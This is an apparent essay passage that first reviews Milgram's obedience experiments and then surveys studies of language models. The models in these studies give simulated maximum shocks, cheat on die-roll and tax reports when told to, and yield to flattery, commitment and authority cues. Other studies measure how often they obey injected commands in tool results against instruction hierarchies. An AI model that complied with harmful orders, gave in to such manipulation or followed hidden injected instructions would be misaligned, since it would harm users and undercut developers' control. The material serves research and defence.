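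The fourth prod may also fail because it is obviously false. Denying that people have a choice may draw their attention to the fact that they do. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* describes one defiant subject, a Dutch immigrant named Jan Rensaleer, who replied that he did have a choice when the experimenter told him he had none. Reminding people of their freedom seems to help them refuse. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, fewer people obeyed an experimenter's instructions to kill bugs when the instructions stressed that the decision was theirs.

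Even so, instructions had a very large effect in Milgram's laboratory. The most important one, which every teacher heard at the start, was to move up a switch after each wrong answer. In a later version, Milgram let 40 teachers choose the level of each shock themselves, and only one went to 450 volts. Under instructions, 65% did so, which gives a persuasion rate of about 64%, though the two versions also differed in how the learner protested. People generally followed a rule they had accepted at the beginning, and many gave in to a polite reminder of it. The experiment does not show that a bare command could move someone once the reminders had failed.

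### Why people went on

Milgram's explanation was that people under an authority enter an *agentic state*, in which they see themselves as instruments of somebody else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. He had in mind officials such as Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and whom the philosopher Hannah Arendt portrayed as a thoughtless bureaucrat. But *Shock Treatment* cites more recent historical research showing that Eichmann and others like him knew what they were doing, believed in it, and found new ways to do it better. The agentic state also fits poorly with the fact that Milgram's subjects trembled and sweated, since they would have had less reason to do so if they no longer felt responsible.

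*Working Toward the Experimenter* offers an alternative called *engaged followership*, the view that people obey because they identify with the leader and want to help achieve the leader's goals. Milgram's subjects thought they were contributing to science at a famous university, which would explain why appeals to the experiment worked better than commands. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested this view with an online task modelled on Milgram's. In two studies, people who thought they were helping neuroscience continued longer than people who thought they were helping social science, which seemed less like real science. A third study did not find this difference.

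*Becoming a teacher* raises two further objections. Social psychologists judged that people in the most widely cited version of Milgram's experiment would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet that version had one of the highest rates of obedience. In another experiment, people were just as obedient when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (2026) links refusal to a person's sense of responsibility and attitudes towards authority, and concludes that identification with the experimenter alone cannot explain it.

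A third possibility is that many people did not believe in the shocks. Milgram says that nearly all of them did. In interviews afterwards, they rated the pain of the last few shocks at 13.42 out of 14 on average. But in a later questionnaire of people from all the versions, only a little over half said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks. About a quarter had some doubts but thought he probably was. Those who had defied the experimenter were more likely to say that they had fully believed. Disbelief may therefore have made it easier to obey, although people who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to claim afterwards that they had not believed in the shocks.

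#### What the tapes show

The most recent evidence comes from Milgram's own recordings. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 sessions from four versions of the experiment. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and give the correct answer. None of the fully obedient people completed all these steps for every shock. On average, they left out or spoiled at least one step in 48.4% of their shocks. People who eventually refused to continue left out or spoiled a step in 30.6% of theirs, and several of them followed the procedure perfectly until they quit.

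Participants who obeyed most often broke the rules by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. He could not have heard it, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock. The experimenter rarely corrected the participants for this.

These lapses are hard to explain by engaged followership, because someone devoted to the science would hardly have neglected the memory test. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter's silence amounted to coercion, because he still expected the shocks to continue after the stated rules had stopped applying. But the tapes cannot show what people were thinking, and panic or haste could have caused the same lapses. Timing may also explain part of the difference between the two groups, since lapses became much more common as the learner's protests grew, and the people who refused left before the end.

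Milgram also noticed that many people seemed afraid of appearing rude or arrogant if they refused to continue in front of the experimenter. This fear fits most of these observations, since a person who felt it might obey in great distress, hurry through the procedure to get it over with, and find refusal easier when the experimenter was farther away. Nobody has shown that it was the main cause of obedience, and different people probably had different reasons.

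### Language models as Milgram's teacher

In 2022 Aher and colleagues reproduced the broad human pattern with a model from the GPT-3 family, which is now only of historical interest. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) gave the teacher's part to 11 newer open-weight models in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*. A script supplied the words of the experimenter and the learner. The model had 12 buttons to press, one after another, and had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE", after which it could add comments. When the model refused, the script urged it to continue, up to five times in a run, and the next refusal ended the run. Models could therefore quit more easily than Milgram's subjects, who faced a new set of prods each time they refused.

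Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied three things. They either kept the model's comments in the conversation or deleted them, so that the model saw only its past choices. The last prod was either Milgram's fourth or a threat to shut the model down. In half of the runs, the software inserted "PRESSED" for every odd-numbered shock, as if the model had chosen it. These variations gave eight conditions, with 30 runs per model in each, for a total of 2,640 runs.

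The condition closest to Milgram's included the comments but no threat and no inserted presses. The last three columns of the table refer to this condition.

| Model | Runs to the last shock, all conditions (of 240) | Runs to the last shock (of 30) | Average highest button (of 12) | Replies in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 230 | 28 | 11.9 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 202 | 15 | 10.4 | 0% |
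| gpt-oss-20b | 183 | 20 | 10.8 | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74 | 0 | 7.4 | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61 | 1 | 9.0 | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 8.2 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 0 | 3.5 | 19.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7 | 0 | 5.3 | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 3 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0.5% |

In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's study, only 800 of the 2,640 runs (30%) reached the last shock, and three models accounted for 615 of those. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the share was 20%, far below the 65% in his first experiment. Pihlakas and Dagohoy stress that most models reached or approached the last shock, which is true of each model's most obedient run, since every model except Kimi-K2.5 reached it at least once. An average over these models means little, because LFM2 nearly always went to the end and Kimi never did. Size does not explain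 the differences. DeepSeek-V3 is many times larger than Llama 3.1 8B and went to the end much more often.

The threat of shutdown barely changed how many runs went to the end, with 406 under the threat and 394 without it. Many of the obedient runs never reached the last prod. In three of the conditions, Gemma pressed every button without refusing, so it needed no prods.

#### Refusals that the software threw away

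If a reply did not begin with one of the two permitted words, the software discarded it and asked again. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that most of these replies were refusals, though they have not checked this systematically. If they are right, some models complied only because the software had discarded an earlier refusal.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time but puts half of its refusals in the wrong format. Of every 100 replies, 20 are presses, 40 are valid refusals and 40 are invalid refusals, which the software discards. The software then records a press in 20 of the 60 valid replies, or 33%, although the model pressed in only 20% of all its replies.

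This could matter a great deal for the two gpt-oss models, which used the wrong format in 32% to 62% of their replies, depending on the condition. Together they produced 244 of the 800 runs that reached the last shock. The problem cannot explain the results for LFM2 and Gemma, which almost never broke the format. There is also an error in the other direction, because a run with too many invalid replies in a row ended and counted as a refusal.

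An agent that works through software could have the same problem outside the laboratory. If the software accepts only a fixed set of commands and none of them means "I won't do this", the software may repeat the request until the agent complies.

#### Whether the models were continuing their own pattern

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, so a long series of "PRESSED" may make another "PRESSED" more likely, regardless of what the word means. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose this as one cause of the obedience, and two of their results seem to support it. When they deleted the models' comments, leaving mostly a bare list of presses, the share of runs that reached the end rose from 25% to 36%. DeepSeek-V3 changed most, from 8 of 120 runs to 66. Inserting presses that the models had not chosen raised the share from 26% to 35%.

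Both results have simpler explanations. The deleted comments contained the model's doubts and its reasons for them, so without them it had less information against continuing. The inserted presses halved the number of times a model had to decide. If a model had a 10% chance of finally refusing at each button, it would get through 12 decisions 28% of the time but six decisions 53% of the time, even if its earlier presses had no influence on it. Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran no significance tests. They suggest a better experiment, which would hide the model's past actions from it and see whether obedience falls.

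#### Whether the models took the scene as real

A team at the University of Haifa got a much higher figure. In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the brain researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes 80 runs with agents built on several models, including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and a version of Kimi. The agents went to 450 volts in 79% of the runs, compared with 65% of the 40 men in Milgram's first experiment. With samples this small, chance could account for the difference.

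The researchers did not tell the agents that the experiment was a simulation. But if an agent refused because it was an AI, they told it to imagine that it was human. This removed one reason for refusing, but it also made the experiment role play. Milgram's study is in many textbooks, so the models have almost certainly met descriptions of it in training. An agent playing a human may therefore repeat what Milgram's participants did. An agent that recognises the experiment may also know that the learner is an actor and that nobody gets hurt.

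Pihlakas and Dagohoy face the same difficulty. Their models often expressed distress while they kept pressing the button, as Milgram's subjects did, but a character in a story would express distress too. Ben-Zion emphasises that the agents afterwards rated high voltages as less moral than low ones. An agent only has to know that a stronger shock is worse to give that rating, so it does not show whether the agent believed the learner was real when it pressed the button.

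The possibility that the models thought the orders were fictional is not entirely reassuring, because an agent that follows harmful orders when they look like fiction might also follow real orders that look like fiction.

### The same instructions for people and models

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) avoided many of these problems by using a task with no imaginary victim. Someone sees ten rolls of a die and reports each number, which earns that many cents. Reporting the ten rolls in the experiment honestly would earn 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60. First, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report for them. Some asked for honest reports, some for a little cheating and some for as much as possible. The researchers then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 other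 people, whom they paid extra for following them.

When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. About half of the people refused, even though refusing cost them money. Across the die-roll task and a second task about taxes, people complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully. Even if the rate for die rolls was 40%, the odds of compliance were more than 70 times as high for the three most compliant models as for people. Both people and models nearly always reported honestly when told to, so only a few of them would have cheated without being asked.

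People might write differently to a machine than to a person, so the researchers also gave each group the instructions written for the other. Models still complied, and many people still refused.

The gap was smaller in the tax task. People earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax on the declared amount, which went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models associated the mention of taxes with well-known rules. The models may also have treated a die roll for a few cents as an exercise in which honesty hardly mattered.

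A person who cheats for somebody else has to live with having done it, but the researchers assume that a model does not. Asking GPT-4o many times is also more like asking one person many times than like asking 975 different people, because all its answers come from one set of internal numbers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a differently trained model would behave. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well respond differently.

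#### Orders not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models by adding one of three messages. The first said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second said that false reports of die rolls are dishonest, and the third forbade false reports. They put the message in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instructions.

GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received. The three newer models still cheated most of the time unless the user's instructions ended with a flat ban. The same ban worked less well in the system prompt, even though developers train models to give the system prompt more weight. The ban in the user's text may have worked better because it came last. The models responded best to the message most like an order, whereas Burger's participants responded worst to the prod most like an order. The two results are not strictly comparable,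 because the ban forbade harm while the prod demanded it, and only people who had already refused received the prod.

#### Cheating without asking for it

People can also get an agent to cheat without telling it to. In two earlier experiments by the same team, about 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When people had to write exact rules for a simple program to report the rolls, about 75% asked for honest reports, but about 15% did when they only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let people profit from cheating without spelling it out.

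### Rank and authority at work

In Köbis's experiment, the person giving the instructions had no special authority. Two studies from other settings suggest that claims of authority make models even more compliant. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that such claims were the most effective kind of framing.

Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a 2026 study in which researchers gave pairs of agents unequal roles, such as manager and employee, and let them talk for 10 to 15 exchanges. They did this hundreds of times with each of six models. The lower-ranking agents were easier to persuade and more likely to comply with harmful requests, although some effects were subtle and some requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, thinks the models are copying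 the way people of different rank talk to each other in their training data.

The stakes are higher in medicine, where a doctor in charge may give a mistaken order. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* reports on 20 models that made more than 10 million decisions about patients. Some prompts were neutral, while others added one of six kinds of pressure, such as a claim of authority, a threat, urgency or an offer to take responsibility. The models chose or endorsed something potentially harmful in 11.7% of cases overall. The rate was 30% with real discharge recommendations that the researchers had altered to include an unsafe request, compared with 8.1% with invented cases.

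A short reminder to check the instruction, or to pass it to someone else if it seemed unsafe, lowered the rate of harmful answers in the discharge cases from 46.6% to 24.5%. These figures combine neutral prompts with all six kinds of pressure, so they do not show how much the pressure added. But with or without the reminder, neutral prompts led to the fewest harmful answers, and claims of authority and offers to take responsibility led to the most.

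Milgram's theory of the agentic state implies that people will obey more readily when somebody else offers to take responsibility, because they may feel relieved of the blame. A model has no career or medical licence to lose, so the offer relieves it of very little. The offer may still work on models because, in the human writing they learned from, people who receive such an offer often go ahead.

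## Flattery, commitment and other social pressure, and what resists them

On average, people are slightly more likely to comply with a request, even from someone with no authority over them, if that person first compliments them, does them a favour or mentions that everybody else has agreed. In a large test, language models complied with 35.3% of requests they should have refused, and with 51.3% when the requests included such appeals. Developers try to protect models by training them to rank instructions by who gives them, which works almost perfectly in some recent models and very poorly in others.

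### Cialdini's seven principles

In his book *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini groups these appeals under seven principles. *Authority* is the tendency to follow people who seem to be experts or officials. *Commitment* is the wish to stay consistent with what one has already said or done, and *reciprocity* is the sense that one should return a favour. *Liking* is the tendency to give in more readily to someone one likes, which is how flattery works, and *unity* is the same tendency towards someone seen as one of one's own. *Social proof* means taking other people's behaviour as a guide. *Scarcity* means that a thing seems more valuable when it is rare or about to run out.

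In the best-known demonstration of commitment, in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in front of their homes. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Among those who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed, which gives a persuasion rate of 71%. Later experiments rarely found such a large effect. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the studies in 1983, they found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies had found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

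A related technique relies on reciprocity. Someone asks for a very large favour, is refused, and then asks for a smaller one. The smaller request can feel like a concession that deserves something in return. Daniel O'Keefe and Scott Hale's meta-analysis of the technique found an average correlation of about 0.10, which is roughly the difference between 45% and 55% of people agreeing, or a persuasion rate of 18%.

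Social proof has similarly modest effects. In 2008 Noah Goldstein, Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius reported that 44% of hotel guests reused their towels when a card said that most guests did, compared with 35% when the card mentioned only the environment. Some later studies found no such advantage, but a 2016 analysis of seven experiments supported a small effect.

### The same principles on language models

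In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), including Cialdini, tested all seven principles on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models reasoned before answering. For each principle, the researchers wrote two prompts of similar length, tone and context, only one of which used the principle. Both prompts ended with the same request, which came in six versions. The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, version, principle and prompt, or 126,000 in all.

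Another language model rated each answer as no compliance, partial compliance or full compliance, so the reported rates may not be simple shares of conversations. If they are treated as proportions, the overall rise from 35.3% to 51.3% is a persuasion rate of about 25%, and the appeals nearly doubled the odds of compliance. The table applies the same calculation to each principle:

| Principle | Without the appeal | With the appeal | Persuasion rate | Change in log-odds |
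|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 68% | 1.7 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 44% | 0.9 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 29% | 1.0 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 13% | 0.5 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 9% | 0.4 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 9% | 0.4 |

Even without an appeal, compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, so a request's setting mattered about as much as the strongest appeal. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because each effect depends heavily on how they worded the principle.

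The commitment result is also hard to interpret. The model first agreed to a milder request, and that answer was still in its input when it received the real one. The model may have been continuing a pattern in the text, as the models in the shock experiment may have done after pressing several buttons.

The researchers deliberately chose requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes granted, where an appeal can change the compliance rate most. The average appeal added about 0.66 to the log-odds of compliance. The same increase would raise a compliance rate of 1% to only 1.9%.

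In a preliminary study of GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before answering, the appeals had raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, a persuasion rate of 58%. Newer models seem harder to persuade, but the earlier study also included an easier request, so the difference does not show how much reasoning helped. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would "be surprised if the problem ever goes away completely".

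### When two instructions compete

When a model refuses a harmful request, the refusal reflects a mix of social pressure and safety training. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models 50 pairs of harmless, conflicting instructions.

To frame the instructions, they wrote 400 short phrases covering 13 strategies, many of them taken from Cialdini. Each phrase had between 3 and 19 words and could go with any instruction. The researchers put both instructions into one user message, with a phrase before the second, and tested each pair in both orders so that a preference for one task would not distort the results. Another model sorted the answers by which instruction they followed. These are the averages for the five models, with no phrase and with nonsense text for comparison, leaving out the few answers that followed neither instruction:

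| Text before the second instruction | Second only | First only | Both attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 9% | 87% |
| Nonsense | 26% | 30% | 42% |
| Story or hypothetical | 38% | 21% | 40% |
| Emotional appeal | 45% | 23% | 30% |
| Favour, rapport or consistency | 45% | 26% | 27% |
| Rank, authority or override | 55% | 22% | 22% |

On average, the meaningful phrases raised the share of answers that followed only the second instruction from 4% to 47%. Nonsense text produced about half of that increase, partly because the two Qwen models sometimes treated it as a heading. Compared with nonsense, the meaningful phrases had a persuasion rate of 28%. The models followed the first instruction slightly more often than the second when the text was nonsense, but followed the second twice as often as the first when it was meaningful.

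The five models mostly responded similarly to the same phrases. When the strategies were ranked by effectiveness on each model, the correlations between models were 0.78 to 0.99, excluding the smallest, Mistral-7B. But appeals to reciprocity were among the three most effective strategies and social proof was among the two least effective, almost the reverse of what Meincke and colleagues found. Neither study therefore supports general advice about which principle works best on models.

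The exact phrase mattered a lot. Models followed only the second instruction 74% to 85% of the time with the ten most effective phrases, and less than 11% of the time with the ten least effective. "Make this the sole focus right now" was among the most effective and "Please don't abandon me with" among the least.

### Why models respond to social cues

Meincke and colleagues think the most likely cause is the human writing that models learn from, in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat their own group more leniently than strangers. A model may have learned which replies tend to follow such cues just as it learned that "Paris" follows "The capital of France is". They think human feedback adds to the effect. The people who rate answers during training prefer polite and cooperative ones, which may teach a model to give in.

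A third explanation is that the model draws a sensible conclusion about the speaker. Someone who calls a task urgent probably wants it done first. Geng and colleagues point out that responding to such cues is not necessarily a flaw.

Researchers could separate the first two explanations by giving the same cues to one model at different stages of training. If the model learned the response from human text, the cues should already work before anyone has rated its answers. If feedback is the main cause, the effect should grow sharply once training on ratings begins, and should shrink when raters reward well-judged refusals. A model at the first stage does not reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities it assigns to an agreeing reply and a refusing one.

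Comparing languages is another way to test for copying, because customs of giving orders differ between them. In *Imperative Interference* (2026), an instruction never to use a certain tool was essential in the English version of a system prompt but useless in the Spanish one. The paper attributes this to the different social weight of commands in the two languages. But models have usually seen much more English than Spanish, which could also explain the difference.

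If models respond to cues through sensible inference, a cue should stop working once the model is told that it is uninformative. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested a similar prediction. Models reported how unpleasant a task was after using a tool whose description suggested relief, and some runs included an instruction to treat that description as cosmetic. In two of the four models, the description still affected the reports despite the instruction. A third model, Claude Opus, stopped using the tool. The experiment covered models' reports about themselves, and the results might differ for whether a model grants a request.

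Sensible inference also fits some of the persuasion results better than others. A compliment does not make a harmful request more legitimate, and praise had one of the smallest effects in the Meincke study. But a claim of shared identity had a much larger effect, even though it is hardly more informative, since anyone can type it.

Geng and colleagues' phrases are less helpful here because many of them indicate which instruction the user cares about. A model that follows "Make this the sole focus right now" has understood the user correctly. Nonsense text does not control for this. A better control would point to the second instruction in neutral words, such as "Do this one", to test whether a favour or a job title has any further effect. More than one of the three explanations could be right, and different cues may work for different reasons.

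### How people resist

People learn from experience how salespeople and campaigners try to persuade them, and discount an appeal once they recognise the motive. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright called this *persuasion knowledge* in 1994. It helps explain why flattery and similar tactics worked less well when the motive was obvious, as Randall Gordon found in a 1996 meta-analysis. People need some spare attention to use this knowledge. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people with other things on their minds were less suspicious of a salesperson's compliments.

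Reasoning models sometimes recognise flattery too. In the Meincke study, one model's reasoning included the line "The user is trying to butter me up", but praise still raised compliance on average. Researchers could test whether recognition protects a model by comparing the answers that followed such remarks with other answers to the same prompt.

Pressure can also provoke resistance. In 1966 Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom want to restore it, for example by doing the opposite of what they were told, and he called this *reactance*. The theory suggests that a persuader should leave people an obvious way out. In 2013 Christopher Carpenter combined 42 studies of requests that ended with a reminder such as "but you are free to refuse", and found that on average the reminder made people more likely to agree. In the bug-killing experiment, by contrast,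 stressing people's freedom made them less obedient. The reminder may remove a reason to resist an ordinary request, but give people permission to refuse one they already find repugnant.

Geng and colleagues found that phrases implying guilt or obligation sometimes made a model less likely to follow the instruction they accompanied. This looks like reactance, people's resistance to threats to their freedom, but training could also explain it. In the human writing the model learned from, guilt trips may often come before refusals, or the people who rated its answers may have preferred those that resisted manipulation.

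People can also check what they are told before acting on it. Someone who gets an urgent email from their manager can ring the manager to confirm it, and someone who doubts a salesperson's claim can look it up or wait a day. A model that answers in a chat usually cannot verify who is typing and has to reply at once, so it needs a different kind of protection.

### How models should rank instructions

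Software marks each part of the input as coming from the developer, the user or a web page, and a user cannot normally change that. Developers therefore train models to rank each part by its source, regardless of any claims in the text.

OpenAI ranks instructions in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, which determines what the model should do when they conflict.

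The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, gave tools less authority than users. It required models to treat any instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool results as "information rather than instructions to follow", as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar in practice to the one before it. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more emphasis on what people intend, because instructions cannot cover every situation.

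Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes a similar order. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build products with it, then users. The order is not strict, since a business cannot turn Claude against its own users and loses trust if it asks for something clearly harmful. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but not simply obey. Anthropic also wants Claude to doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to keep to its firmest limits even when it cannot immediately answer an argument for crossing them. This last rule guards against clever persuasion, but it would also make Claude ignore a good argument.

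In the Meincke study, the pressure came from the user, whom the model should normally obey. Ranking developers above users helps only if a developer has forbidden the request. Otherwise, the model has to recognise that the request crosses a limit the user has no right to change.

### How well the ranking holds

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on more than 2,300 conflicts. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. In some tests, the system prompt forbade something, such as a particular word, and the user asked for it. In others, the user set an ordinary task, and a web page, email or other tool result contained an instruction that the user had not authorised. The table shows how often the higher-ranked instruction held:

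| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

A model that obeys its system prompt, such as Grok 4.20, may still follow commands hidden in a web page. The tested models resisted about 80% of attempts to extract private information, but only about 50% of attempts to change the format or language of an answer. Commercial models did better than open-weight ones, especially against text from tools, where commercial models averaged 79.3% and open-weight models 55.5%.

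Warnings helped some models. A detailed notice not to trust tool results raised the average score from 63.4% to 76.2% and Grok 4.20's from 31.0% to 88.9%, but made no difference to Qwen 3 235B. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, telling the model to ignore attempts to override a rule raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%.

A system prompt normally comes first, has its own channel and reads like a policy, any of which could explain why models follow it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these features separately while keeping each instruction's text fixed. They tested 14 open-weight models, most both with and without reasoning. The first of two conflicting instructions won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. Position therefore mattered a great deal, although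 it is very weak evidence of who has the right to decide.

Putting a policy in the system prompt helped less than developers intend. In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, every model followed a policy over conflicting instructions less often when it was at the start of the real system prompt than when the same text was at the start of a user message labelled as the operator's policy. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. In most conflicts, the Qwen models followed later instructions over a policy in the system prompt. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which were specifically trained on which messages take priority, mostly followed the policy when they acted at all.

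When every instruction had an explicit priority number, reasoning helped the Qwen models follow the numbers. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, did so 73% of the time without reasoning and 91% with it. But no model kept to even two levels of priority in 95% of its answers. The models mentioned that instructions conflicted in at most 2.9% of answers, so a user would rarely learn that the model had ignored an instruction.

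*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) suggests that models sometimes fail to follow the system prompt even when they detect that the user's instructions conflict with it. Of eight models, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity showed which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, the researchers raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%, though they tried this on only four conflicts.

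A ranking also cannot settle a conflict between instructions of equal rank. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) compared ways of combining two such instructions, such as joining them with "and" or assigning them to two personas. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), changing the way they were combined shifted the answers by an average of 0.28. Rewording the connecting phrase shifted them by only 0.02 to 0.08, depending on the model.

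Social cues can work against the ranking. Laddha and colleagues cite a study by Geng and others in which phrases such as "CEO requires", inside an ordinary user message, influenced models more than the system channel did. In another study they cite, a note that falsely attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source" made seven of eight models abandon 45% to 88% of their correct answers to trivia questions. A well-trained model would ignore such claims, because the software has not confirmed them.

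The newest commercial models resist far better than these open-weight ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of attempts hidden in outside content. An agent that reads many web pages still faces a substantial risk from hidden commands. If each one has a 2.87% chance of working, independently of the others, an agent that meets 25 of them has about a 52% chance of obeying at least one.

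## Prompting as control in the engineer's sense

An attacker who hides commands in web pages needs only one wording that makes an agent obey, while the agent's developer wants assurance that no such wording exists. Engineers ask similar questions about machines in *control theory*, the study of how to bring a system into a desired condition and keep it there. Researchers applying it to language models have found that a few tokens, chosen by a computer search, can usually make a model produce a particular next word. But people who write ordinary instructions often fail to get the behaviour they want, even from strong models.

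### From a thermostat to a prompt

In a heated room, the *state* is the temperature of the air and walls, the *input* is heat from the boiler, and the *output* is the reading on the thermometer. The *reachable set* contains every reading the boiler could produce from the present state. A boiler can only add heat, so on a warm day a reading of 10 °C is outside the reachable set of a room at 20 °C. A system is *controllable* over a range of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting state.

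A thermostat works by *feedback*, measuring the temperature and switching the boiler on or off to correct it. A timer that runs the boiler for an hour every morning, whatever the temperature, is an *open-loop* controller. Whether the room is controllable depends only on whether suitable inputs exist, so a room with a useless thermostat can still be controllable.

A single prompt is like the timer, and a conversation in which the user corrects the model is like the thermostat. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) notes that such a user sees only the model's replies, whereas an engineer with access to the model's internal activity can measure and adjust it directly.

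### Which words a prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues treated a piece of fixed text as the starting state and a prompt placed in front of it as the input. An output is reachable if some prompt of at most *k* tokens makes the model produce it straight after the fixed text. They measured controllability as the share of target outputs that are reachable.

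The researchers took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts that would make a model continue each one with a chosen token. The search could combine tokens that made no sense together. The models always produced the most probable token, which removed chance from their output.

| Target token | Reachable with a prompt of at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| The one that came next in the article | Over 97%, in all three models |
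| One of the 75 that the model rated most likely | At least 85%, in all three models |
| Any token, from the most to the least likely | 46%, in Falcon-7b |

The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because a model often rates the true next word highly without an added prompt. The third is more surprising. Among the tokens that the search could reach, the least likely needed prompts about as short as the others, in some cases four tokens or fewer, even though they needed a bigger increase in log-odds to become the model's top prediction.

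These percentages are minimums, since the search may have missed prompts that would have worked. Showing that no prompt can produce an output takes a mathematical argument. Bhargava and colleagues found one for *self-attention*, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. This step adds contributions from the fixed text and from the prompt. If the fixed text pulls the result away from the target by more than the prompt can cancel, the target is unreachable. A prompt of *k* tokens can cancel at most *k* × *γ*, where *γ* depends on the fixed text, the model's internal numbers and the largest values a token can have. If the unwanted pull is 1.5 and *γ* is 0.2, no prompt of seven tokens or fewer can work, because 7 × 0.2 is only 1.4. A prompt of eight might work, but the bound does not guarantee it.

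The allowance grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so the bound rules out fewer targets for longer prompts. But the bound covers only one self-attention step, and a language model has many, with other calculations in between, so it does not show which words a whole model can or cannot produce.

For longer outputs, counting limits what prompts can produce. A model that always picks the most probable token gives one output for each prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many outputs of 11 tokens as prompts of 10, so those prompts can produce at most one in 50,000 of the outputs. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved a similar limit for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their limit holds even if the input consists of freely adjustable numbers instead of words.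 When they tested small open-weight models, success stayed high up to a certain output length and then fell sharply. That length grew in proportion to the length of the input. Most of the outputs that the limit excludes are gibberish, so it offers little protection against someone who wants a short, harmful sentence.

### Arriving at a meaning almost every time

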